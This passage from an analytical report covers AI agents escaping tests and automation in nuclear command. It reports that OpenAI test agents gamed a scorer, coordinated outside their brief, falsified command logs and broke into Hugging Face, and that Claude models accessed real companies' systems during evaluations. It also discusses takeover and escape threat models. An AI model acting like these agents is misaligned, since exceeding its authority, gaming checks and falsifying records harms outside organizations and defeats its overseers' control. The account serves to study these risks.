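The two accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says a primary driver was looking up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents on the board had already worked out how to produce the flags by cheating. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they got the flags, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such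 check, so the attack gained the agents nothing. They could have passed by submitting the flags.

Both accounts describe cheating on a test, and neither describes a wish to damage Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

The agents acted without malice, but Wijk and colleagues found that they recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway, arguing that the research would be useful and that they should help their peers. One agent stopped because its instructions didn't cover real infrastructure at Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization. A few agents refused to take part.

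Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, but they had only six days on site. To get through the material, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had carried out the attack. They caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, and they can't rule out that it misled them. Their account of motive is less certain than their account of what happened.

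In the four-cell table, this case belongs where people did not set the harmful aim and the system took the access, but it fits imperfectly on both counts. OpenAI had asked for attacks, though only on the test programs, and some agents got their aims from other agents, which handed out hundreds of assignments. The agents also took only part of their access. OpenAI granted the connection to the package service, the agents inherited that service's internet connection, and they then took access to Hugging Face.

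Whether the danger was engineered or emergent depends on what OpenAI knew. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 4 July, the agents used the package service so heavily that it went down. The security team blocked a route that agents had used to gain extra privileges, rebuilt the service, and allowed the tests to resume. OpenAI says the people who led that response didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' activity meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company's technical report as an admission that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

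According to OpenAI, different people knew different parts of the evidence, and nobody put them together in time. On that account the company was negligent, and the danger was, narrowly, emergent. It would have been engineered if one person had seen all the evidence and recklessly restarted the tests anyway, or if the company had purposely kept its teams ignorant of each other's findings, which would have been wilful blindness. The account comes from the company whose conduct is in question, and the outside investigators' terms excluded how well OpenAI had responded.

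OpenAI had also left off many of the protections it applies to models in public use. In later tests, restoring the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases. The company estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

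### Anthropic's models and three organizations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment, or while interacting with one, and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that a third party supplied the environments.

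The models were tasked with breaking into fictional targets in an isolated environment, but a configuration error left it connected to the internet. According to Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with its testing partner and doesn't believe the models were deliberately trying to escape.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000 across all runs. To measure how often Claude attacks outsiders when it can, the rate should count only runs with an open route to the internet, because a run without one couldn't have produced an incident, however the model behaved.

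These incidents are even harder to place in the table. People told the models to attack, which suggests the upper row, but they meant the targets to be invented companies. A model that attacks a real company because it mistakes it for part of the exercise is making a factual error. If it carries on after discovering that the company is real, it is doing something nobody asked for. Paganini reports that the three models involved, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype, each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. The three incidents may therefore need different descriptions, even though they had the same kind of cause.

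The access is ambiguous for a different reason, which is that the systems involved had different owners. Anthropic and its partner controlled the internet connection and left it open by mistake, but they had no authority to grant access to the three organizations' systems. A model's access to the internet can therefore be misconfigured while its access to a company's systems is taken. The table should classify access from the perspective of the owner of the system at risk, because that owner has to decide whether to let an agent in.

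In the AISI tests, the route to the internet was open on purpose. In Anthropic's tests it was open by accident, and at OpenAI the agents created a route themselves. A rule against deliberately connecting test agents to the internet would have prevented only the AISI incident. To prevent the other two, Anthropic needed someone to check that the test environment was closed, and OpenAI needed to trace what its package service could reach.

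### Negligence or a warning

Critics of the phrase "rogue AI" think it shifts the blame from companies to their software. Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, says that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He argues that they communicated because training had rewarded them for it, and that they got out because the security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, also considers the Hugging Face attack an example of negligence. Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* reports both views.

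OpenAI's findings support much of Misra's explanation. The company trains some agents to delegate work to one another, and it believes the unauthorized communication came from that training. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and the training reinforced the habit. But OpenAI didn't want that habit, so Misra has explained the behaviour without showing that anyone intended it.

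Many companies want AI agents that cooperate and don't give up easily. If ordinary training for those qualities can also produce agents that break into other companies, the problem could recur wherever developers train for them.

Poor security is also only a partial explanation. It accounts for how the agents got out of the test environment, but not for why they left, since a calculator would have stayed inside even with no security. OpenAI also disputes how lax the security was, saying that it had tested the environment and that the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws. The charge of negligence is strongest on the missing monitoring and the unheeded warning signs in May.

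Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees the attack as a sign of worse to come. In a September essay quoted by IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, he warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar behaviour could take over the entire internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, worries that an AI could arrange to run on computers outside its developer's control, where the developer could no longer switch it off. It could then hack more machines or find money to pay for them.

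John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks an internet takeover is unlikely any time soon. The most capable models need enormous data centres, and few places in the world could host a runaway copy. He would worry more if there were evidence that such a model could replicate itself on other systems.

The Hugging Face attack gives Thickstun some support. The agents' models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators, and the attack soon faded. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably killed them. Switching the agents off worked, but OpenAI didn't do it deliberately, because it had not yet noticed the attack. Its security alert came on 19 July, the same day that agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. That cluster ran the agents'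 virtual computers, so the access was not the same as being able to run copies of the model elsewhere. The attack suggests that a developer can lose track of its agents long before it loses the ability to stop them.

In their severity scale, Stix and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for events that do damage on a national scale or worse and are hard to contain. Smaller, easily contained events are "deviations", including the deleted database and Operator's purchase. The Hugging Face attack was far more elaborate than either, but based on the reported damage it would probably still count as a deviation. Stix and colleagues add that some deviations may be early signs of something larger, and that it can be difficult to tell when control is being lost.

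The incident can therefore be described as both negligence and a warning. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major one that might be the last. The disagreement is about how far better security would prevent such incidents. If Misra and Guerrero-Saade are right, a company that follows good practice should be able to run the same models without them. Aguirre and Amodei expect more capable agents to find ways around good practice too. Well-secured tests of stronger models would help to settle this, but another breach at a careless company would not, because it would be consistent with both views.

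The dispute matters most for critical systems with weak defences. Gulf News notes that hospitals, schools and water treatment systems can take years to fix their software and build defences. Aguirre concedes that an AI might have no clear motive to hack a hospital, and finds it easier to imagine a human adversary using AI to do so for ransom or political reasons. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without any grievance against it, because it seemed to hold something useful for their task. Similar agents could attack a poorly defended hospital if its computers seemed to hold something useful.

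### The outages of November 2026

By November 2026 some people were willing to blame rogue AI for ordinary breakdowns. That month, disruptions hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK reports that Markwayne Mullin, the US secretary of homeland security, told Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry thought "SI", meaning superintelligence, could be responsible. Mullin also said he was 98 per cent certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks and described them as unrelated to one another.

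Investigators later linked the FAA's disruption to a router installation. JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a network capacity problem. Neither officials nor the companies reported evidence of malicious AI activity.

None of this belongs in the four-cell table, because there is no sign that an AI system had either the aim or the access. The outages do show how little it takes to disrupt services many people rely on. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity company, also an accident, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Such failures are common enough that an unexplained outage is weak evidence of an AI attack, even when several occur in the same month.

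Ruling AI in or out as a cause of an incident requires reliable records of what each system did, and those may become harder to get. In at least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified entries so that the record showed one command while the agent ran another. These falsifications were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning showed that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Someone investigating a blackout would need a record that the grid agent could not change.

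## Weapons and nuclear command

Armed forces that connect a machine to weapons do so deliberately and want it to be able to kill. Hoffmann's category of "harm by design" covers the deaths they plan for. But the machine can also do harm that nobody planned, by shooting down a friendly aircraft or reporting a nuclear attack that isn't happening. It is then an engineered danger to the enemy and usually an emergent danger to everyone else. If its owners were reckless about such errors, both dangers are engineered.

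Armed forces met this problem long before modern AI, in much simpler machines.

### The Soviet dead hand

In the 1980s the Soviet Union reportedly built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if a surprise attack killed the country's leaders. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) describes how it reportedly works. Once Perimeter is active, a network of sensors looks for signs of a nuclear attack. If the sensors find them, the system waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If no signal comes, it bypasses the normal chain of command and passes the authority to launch to a fairly junior officer on duty. Russian officials described Perimeter as "combat ready" in 2011 and "improved" in 2018.

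The design leaves the launch to an officer, who may have little to go on beyond an automated assessment that an attack has happened and that nobody senior is left to respond.

Perimeter has a defensible purpose. A leader warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide whether to launch at once or risk losing any chance to retaliate. With Perimeter running, the leader can wait to see whether the attack is real, because a real one would bring retaliation anyway. Depp and Scharre accept this reasoning but point out that Perimeter also makes it easier for an accident to lead to nuclear war.

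Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on numbers that outsiders don't have. Suppose leaders would launch by mistake in 2 out of 100 serious false alarms without the device, but in only 0.5 with it. The device then makes the world safer if it causes fewer than 1.5 mistaken launches of its own per 100 such alarms, in which case the risk is justified and its builders aren't reckless. If it causes more than that, it makes the world more dangerous, and its builders could be reckless if they knew the odds.

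Shorter warning times make a dead hand more attractive. In a *Survival* article summarized in Russian by RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, the political scientist Nathan Orlando writes that a Cold War missile took up to half an hour to reach its target, while newer weapons could leave as little as three minutes for a decision. He says the main appeal of a dead hand is certainty, because the strike goes ahead even if part of the command system fails, but he opposes handing the decision to AI.

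A state could also use an automated launch system to bully its neighbours. Fakti's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* reports on research by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, who argue that a leader's nuclear threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would bring retaliation. If the leader has handed the decision to a machine, the other side can't count on the leader backing down. The researchers tested this on more than 100 sitting British MPs and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia attacks Estonia and threatens NATO with a nuclear strike if it intervenes. When a machine rather than a person would carry out the threat, the public was over 13 per cent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and MPs were about 9 per cent more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence.

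Schwartz and Horowitz call the effect moderate, but it still gives governments a reason to automate, or to pretend they have. The machine's threat is more convincing because nobody can stop the system from striking by negotiating with it, even if it has wrongly detected a NATO intervention.

### The false alarm of September 1983

On 5 October 1960 a radar station in Greenland warned the North American air defence command, with 99.9 per cent certainty, that Soviet missiles were on their way. According to Orlando, the station soon explained that its signals had bounced off the Moon, which was rising over Norway.

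Even when a warning system is 99.9 per cent accurate, most of its alarms can be false, because surprise nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system detects every real attack but raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. When the alarm sounds, the probability that an attack is under way is 0.000001/(0.000001 + 0.001), or about 0.1 per cent. If a second, independent system with the same error rate also sounds its alarm, the probability rises to about 50 per cent. The United States therefore requires two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radar, to confirm an attack.

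On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, suspected a malfunction because five missiles were far too few for a first strike and, Depp and Scharre add, because separate early warning radars had not picked up any missiles.

Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. Depp and Scharre write that he reported the alarm as a malfunction. In Orlando's version, he did nothing, although standard procedure required him to inform his superiors, who would almost certainly have ordered a launch. The claim about a launch is a guess, since his superiors never had to decide. In both versions, Petrov did not pass the warning on as an attack.

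The Soviet forces deliberately connected the warning system to nuclear command, but nobody intended it to report missiles that did not exist, so the danger was emergent. Depp and Scharre think an automated system would often lack the understanding of context that Petrov used. Somebody could now program a computer to consider the number of missiles and the lack of radar confirmation, since Petrov's case has made both clues famous. Preparing a machine for the next false alarm is much harder because the clues may be different.

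### The Patriot shootdowns

During the opening phase of the Iraq war in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Unlike Petrov, who had a reason to doubt his equipment, the Patriot operators trusted theirs too much. Depp and Scharre write that humans were in the loop both times, but that a mixture of human and technical failures left them without effective control of a highly automated system they didn't fully understand.

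The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* sets out the definition of autonomous weapons that the Pentagon adopted in 2012. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon can't attack a target until an operator has selected and authorized it. A human "on the loop" can stop an attack but doesn't have to approve it. Neither definition requires the person to understand what the machine is doing.

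Operators often trust automation more than they should, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Depp and Scharre also consider it unrealistic to expect someone who has watched a machine work correctly for hours to notice a sudden error and take over in time. Suppose an air defense battery mistakes one friendly aircraft in 200 for an enemy missile. If its operators catch nine out of ten of these errors, it will attack one friendly aircraft in 2,000. If they approve whatever appears on the screen, it will attack one in 200, even though there is still a human in the loop.

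The shootdowns were emergent because the army wanted the Patriots to destroy enemy missiles and aircraft, and nobody wanted them to kill allied crews. They are also hard to classify only by who gave the final order, because the operators meant to fire but misidentified their targets.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Armed forces now use AI to analyse intelligence, compare plans and track targets. That raises the question of what a language model would recommend in a nuclear crisis. Rivera and co-authors found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear*, a model in one war game justified using nuclear weapons with the words "We have it! Let's use it".

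*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, reports a more elaborate test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and the threatened fall of a regime.

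In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at once. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, presented only as descriptions without numbers or ranks. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident or an unauthorized act. Only the model whose move had changed was told.

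The table gives the percentage of each model's appearances in which its moves reached a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

The percentages fit 14 appearances per model, counting both sides of the game each model played against itself. Gemini's 7 per cent is therefore one case, in which it chose all-out war by the fourth turn, and GPT-5.2's 14 per cent is two. In the main text, Payne attributes both GPT-5.2 cases to the simulated accidents, which raised its choices of a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign to the maximum. In some footnotes, however, he describes them as deliberate.

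No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession at any point in the tournament. The mildest move was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level moves.

GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its appearances and lost to both rivals, but in games with a deadline it used them every time and won 75 per cent. Its opponents had come to predict restraint. In one game Gemini generated a warning that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but it predicted a milder move and lost on that turn.

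There are good reasons not to read these rates as forecasts. Payne assigned the models roles, and some of the prompts encouraged risk-taking. One leader had a reputation for unpredictability, and a scenario about a rising power included a warning that its opportunity might not come again. The games also had winners, and a model playing to win, with no regard for imaginary deaths, may use nuclear weapons as readily as a person playing a board game, much as Summerfield and colleagues' actor plays a gangster. Payne suspects that training may have made concessions unavailable to the models, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation, but players have little reason to concede in a contest that somebody has to win.

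No humans played in the tournament, so it can't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been. Payne cites another 2024 study, by Lamparth and co-authors, that made this comparison in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. It found the models significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

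Payne acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. Even so, GPT-5.2's results are a warning to anyone testing a model for military use. Real nuclear crises have deadlines, and someone who ran only the games without them would have concluded that the model was cautious.

### What states have promised

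Nobody has proposed putting GPT-5.2 in charge of a nuclear arsenal, and seven nuclear-armed states have stated their support for human control, though their wording differs in important ways. The table is based on the Arms Control Association's summary, which lists no such statement by Israel or North Korea.

| State | What the statement covers |
|---|---|
| **United States** (2022, reaffirmed in May 2026) | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
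| **Britain and France** (2022, with the United States) | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| **China** (2024, with the United States) | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| **Russia** (2026) | A "decisive role" for human judgement in the field of nuclear weapons |
| **India** (2026) | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| **Pakistan** | Support for "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use |

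The joint US and Chinese statement dates from a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024. Pranay Vaddi, then a senior arms control official at the White House, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he counts it as a win because both governments' accounts of the meeting included the same sentence, but that he wouldn't call it an agreement. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could detect an apparent attack, judge whether it was real and rank the possible responses, and a president who then picked the top one would still have complied with the statement.

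The American promise also covers the information that reaches the president. Chris McGuire, another former official, told ChinaTalk that people at the Defense Department found the idea weird when he suggested such a promise in 2021. He said it got into the 2022 review of nuclear policy almost because they had bigger worries. The promise's key phrase, "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions", is open to interpretation. Depp and Scharre ask whether it would allow a person simply to hand the president an algorithm's recommendation to attack, or whether that person must understand the data and reach an independent judgement. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress adopted a narrower principle, that the use of AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. That provision does not cover how the president reaches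 those decisions.

In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions of human control and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put it into practice. Russia objects to writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to agree on a definition so that they can't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution published proposals in September 2026, before planned talks between the two governments, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

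An AI agent could exceed its instructions and break into a nuclear command network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Promises about launch decisions don't address this danger, but Sisson's and Jiang's proposals do. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems, and Jiang proposes a military hotline for incidents involving AI. A government under attack might have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the intrusion. If it mistakes an emergent danger for an engineered one, it may retaliate against a government that meant no harm. Payne's simulated accidents created the same problem, since the opponent saw the move but not the mistake behind it. Some models used their own accidents to appear more willing to take risks.

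The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Kimball (2026), the association's executive director, suggests some in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. He would physically separate AI systems that help with early warning from the systems that authorize a launch, so that a false alarm could not trigger one. He would also ban AI software from choosing nuclear targets, in advance or during a war, and have nuclear states report regularly to an international group of experts.

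Physically separating the warning system from the missiles would not have helped Petrov, because the two were already connected only through people. A false warning that convinces a president is as dangerous as one that goes directly to the launch controls. To catch false warnings, Depp and Scharre propose having two AI systems with different algorithms and training data check each other, as satellites and radar do. The second system adds little if both make the same mistakes.

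An article in War on the Rocks goes further, arguing that commitments to human oversight are not enough and that states should set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch. A numerical limit would force governments to compare risks they now discuss separately, but it would be very hard to prove they had met it. Showing from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance was below one in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without an accident. Governments would have to rely on simulations and on estimates for each component, which are least reliable for failures nobody has imagined.

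### The case for automation, and the case against

McGuire calls the slogan of "no AI" in nuclear command, control and communications "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be hugely beneficial in detection and early warning, and would reserve only the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also describes opportunities in more routine work, such as planning and predictive maintenance. Depp and Scharre think better warning and more resilient forces would strengthen deterrence.

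Some advocates would also let AI help with the decision. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* compares such a tool with what a president has now, a few minutes to choose among terrible options. A large team of advisers with days to think would do better than any machine, but they won't be available. A tool that quickly estimated how many civilians each option would kill might lead to a more careful choice.

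That is the right comparison, but the tool would also influence what the president considered. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* raises the concern that commanders under pressure will receive menus of responses generated by algorithms. A president choosing from a menu of strikes may not think of calling the other side. Kimball recounts a warning from Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, that combining many sources of data into one picture can give leaders false confidence in it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), he argues that only human leaders should make launch decisions.

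Automation that helps one side can also frighten the other and could leave it less time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* says that AI could give leaders more time to think by processing satellite and radar data faster. But AI that tracks another country's missiles and submarines could make that country fear losing them in a first strike. It might respond by building more weapons or, Kimball adds, by striking first in a crisis.

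Observers dispute how far any of this has gone. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that armed forces are rapidly adopting AI but not for nuclear decisions, and that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to share such power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Yet the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission because it helps to interpret vast amounts of data. These statements are compatible, because a leader can keep the power to decide while relying increasingly on AI for the information used to make the decision.

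### Autonomous weapons and who sets their limits

Autonomy is advancing faster outside nuclear command. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to speed up its adoption of advanced AI while keeping the systems controllable. His memorandum also gave the department 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons so that AI systems operate within the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

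Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed the same year over fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. A company can refuse to let armed forces use its models for such weapons, but a competitor may accept the work. The Pentagon can set rules for every supplier, but it can also change them when they become inconvenient. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concludes that the law should set the limits, rather than the Pentagon or Silicon Valley acting alone. It supports US Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposal for oversight of military AI and wants any such law to preserve requirements for a human in the loop.

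In the 1980s Congress required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defence systems. A 2023 bill would have denied funds to any system that launches nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. In October 2026 the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to use the fiscal 2027 defence bill to protect safety, ethics and legal obligations as the Pentagon develops military AI.

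Laws about individual weapons may miss a danger of replacing whole units with autonomous systems. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, observes that human soldiers and officers are a safeguard because they can refuse orders in extreme cases. If machines replace them, a hacker, a general planning a coup or a misaligned AI system could take over a decisive share of the force by seizing control at the top. The hacker and the general would be engineered dangers and the misaligned system an emergent one, but all three would exploit the same access.

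Torges draws three remedies from nuclear command. States could authenticate every order cryptographically, limit how much of the force any one point of control can reach, and require more than one person to commit the force. Commanders have good reason to adopt the first two, which protect their own control, but Torges expects them to resist the third because it constrains them. Yet only the third could stop a general who gives a genuine order for an illegitimate purpose.

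Depp and Scharre would also keep nuclear weapons off any drone that can return to base. A country launches a nuclear missile only after deciding to strike, but it can send a nuclear-armed drone on patrol before deciding, and must rely on the drone's software and radio link in the meantime. The US military has lost control of drones before, including a small army drone that flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver in 2017 after its operators lost contact with it. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed uncrewed underwater vehicle that it could in principle send on patrol.

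### Approval in seconds

A person who approves a machine's recommendations controls the decision only if they would probably reject a bad one. The approval rate doesn't show whether they would. An officer who approves 99.9 per cent of recommendations may be checking each one carefully and finding that the machine is almost always right, or may be approving them without looking. Commanders could test this by inserting false recommendations into exercises and counting how many the officer rejects. If the officer rejects almost none, requiring their approval adds a short delay but almost no protection against bad recommendations.

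More time helps only if the decision-maker has independent information to check. Petrov had a few minutes, but he also had radar data and his own idea of what an American attack would look like. A president with ten minutes and a single recommendation might be worse placed than an officer with thirty seconds and an independent source. The wording on the screen also matters. Depp and Scharre give the example of an algorithm trained to recognize missiles that are being fueled. An analyst who sees "fueling" may look for more information, but "preparing to launch" already includes the conclusion that the analyst was supposed to reach.

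People can also make a real decision in advance. A warship captain who expects a missile attack may switch the defences to automatic because no crew could react in time. The captain makes this decision in general terms, before knowing what will appear on the radar. A leader who activates a dead hand makes a similar choice but may have no chance to correct it. Orlando names time, communication and the ability to reassess as the key elements of deterrence, and an automatic launch would remove all three.

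A hurried approval makes it harder to tell whether the danger was engineered or emergent. Suppose an air defence officer has four seconds to approve a shot at what the system labels an enemy missile, and the target turns out to be a friendly aircraft. The officer fired deliberately but did not intend to kill that crew. If the commanders who chose the four-second limit had seen in exercises that officers approve nearly every false recommendation, and had no good reason to deploy the system anyway, they were reckless and the danger was engineered. If they never ran such exercises, they were negligent and the danger was emergent, unless they were wilfully blind.

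The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and research on automation bias have made it well known that a person in the loop may not be in control, which makes it harder for commanders to claim they didn't know. An army that now builds a weapon around four-second approvals and relies on the officer to catch its mistakes has every reason to understand the risk. The officer may still get the blame. Russia, for example, holds that the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force.

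The risk may still be justified. If the target had been a real missile, hesitating could have killed everyone it was aimed at, and an army may reasonably accept a few errors to prevent many more deaths. That argument is much weaker for nuclear weapons. A country whose forces can survive a first strike can wait until it knows whether the attack is real, while a mistaken launch could start the war that the weapons are supposed to deter. Depp and Scharre would therefore respond to faster weapons by making American forces better able to survive an attack, and Kimball wants nuclear states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. Either change would give whoever has to approve a launch more time to find out whether the machine is wrong.

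## The argument that human extinction would need an intention

In their May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They concluded that human extinction "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that ...", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. A nuclear war that began with a false alarm could still kill hundreds of millions of people without anyone having wanted it.

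If the argument is right, a grid operator that connects an unreliable agent could cause a terrible disaster but couldn't end the human species. The argument doesn't rule out extinction from emergent danger, however, because the intention could come from an AI system with an aim that nobody gave it.

### Why some people would probably survive

Vermeer describes the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use each technology. They counted only the death of every human being, so the collapse of society wasn't enough. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

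Nuclear weapons turned out to be the least likely means of extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, the team thinks some people would survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The team considered three ways an AI might bring about a launch: a government might give it a part in the decision, it might deceive the people who decide, or it might take control of the weapons without authorization. These routes matter for preventing a war, but none of them would enable existing weapons to kill more people.

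Geist, another RAND researcher, made a similar judgement in a panel discussion that The Debrief reported, but added that a country could probably build an arsenal capable of causing extinction if it really wanted to.

The team considers a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but it would have to kill almost everyone. A disease that infected all eight billion people and killed 99.99 per cent of them would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. For only 4,000 to survive, the disease would have to kill 99.99995 per cent. Some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and an AI would have to reach them too. The researchers couldn't determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out.

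The researchers don't think an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people could move towards the poles. But some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred megatons of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. People make more plastic than that each year. The Sociable quotes the report as calling this a "true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of the hypothesis, although the researchers were unsure what AI would contribute.

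The hypothesis may therefore already be false for one technology, and it remains undecided for another. Its wording also makes it hard to refute. Only a scenario that is conclusively an extinction threat counts against it, so a danger that the researchers can't rule out doesn't refute it.

### From survivors to an intention

The report's reasoning about intention can be reconstructed in four steps:

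1. People are so numerous, adaptable and dispersed that a disaster involving these technologies would normally leave survivors.
2. To leave no survivors, someone would have to carry out a long series of difficult actions while other people tried to stop them.
3. Nobody carries out such a series of actions without seeking extinction.
4. So extinction by these means requires an actor who seeks it.

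The argument is strongest for pathogens. If an AI system searched for isolated communities after a pandemic had killed almost everyone else, its behaviour would be hard to explain except as an attempt to kill them.

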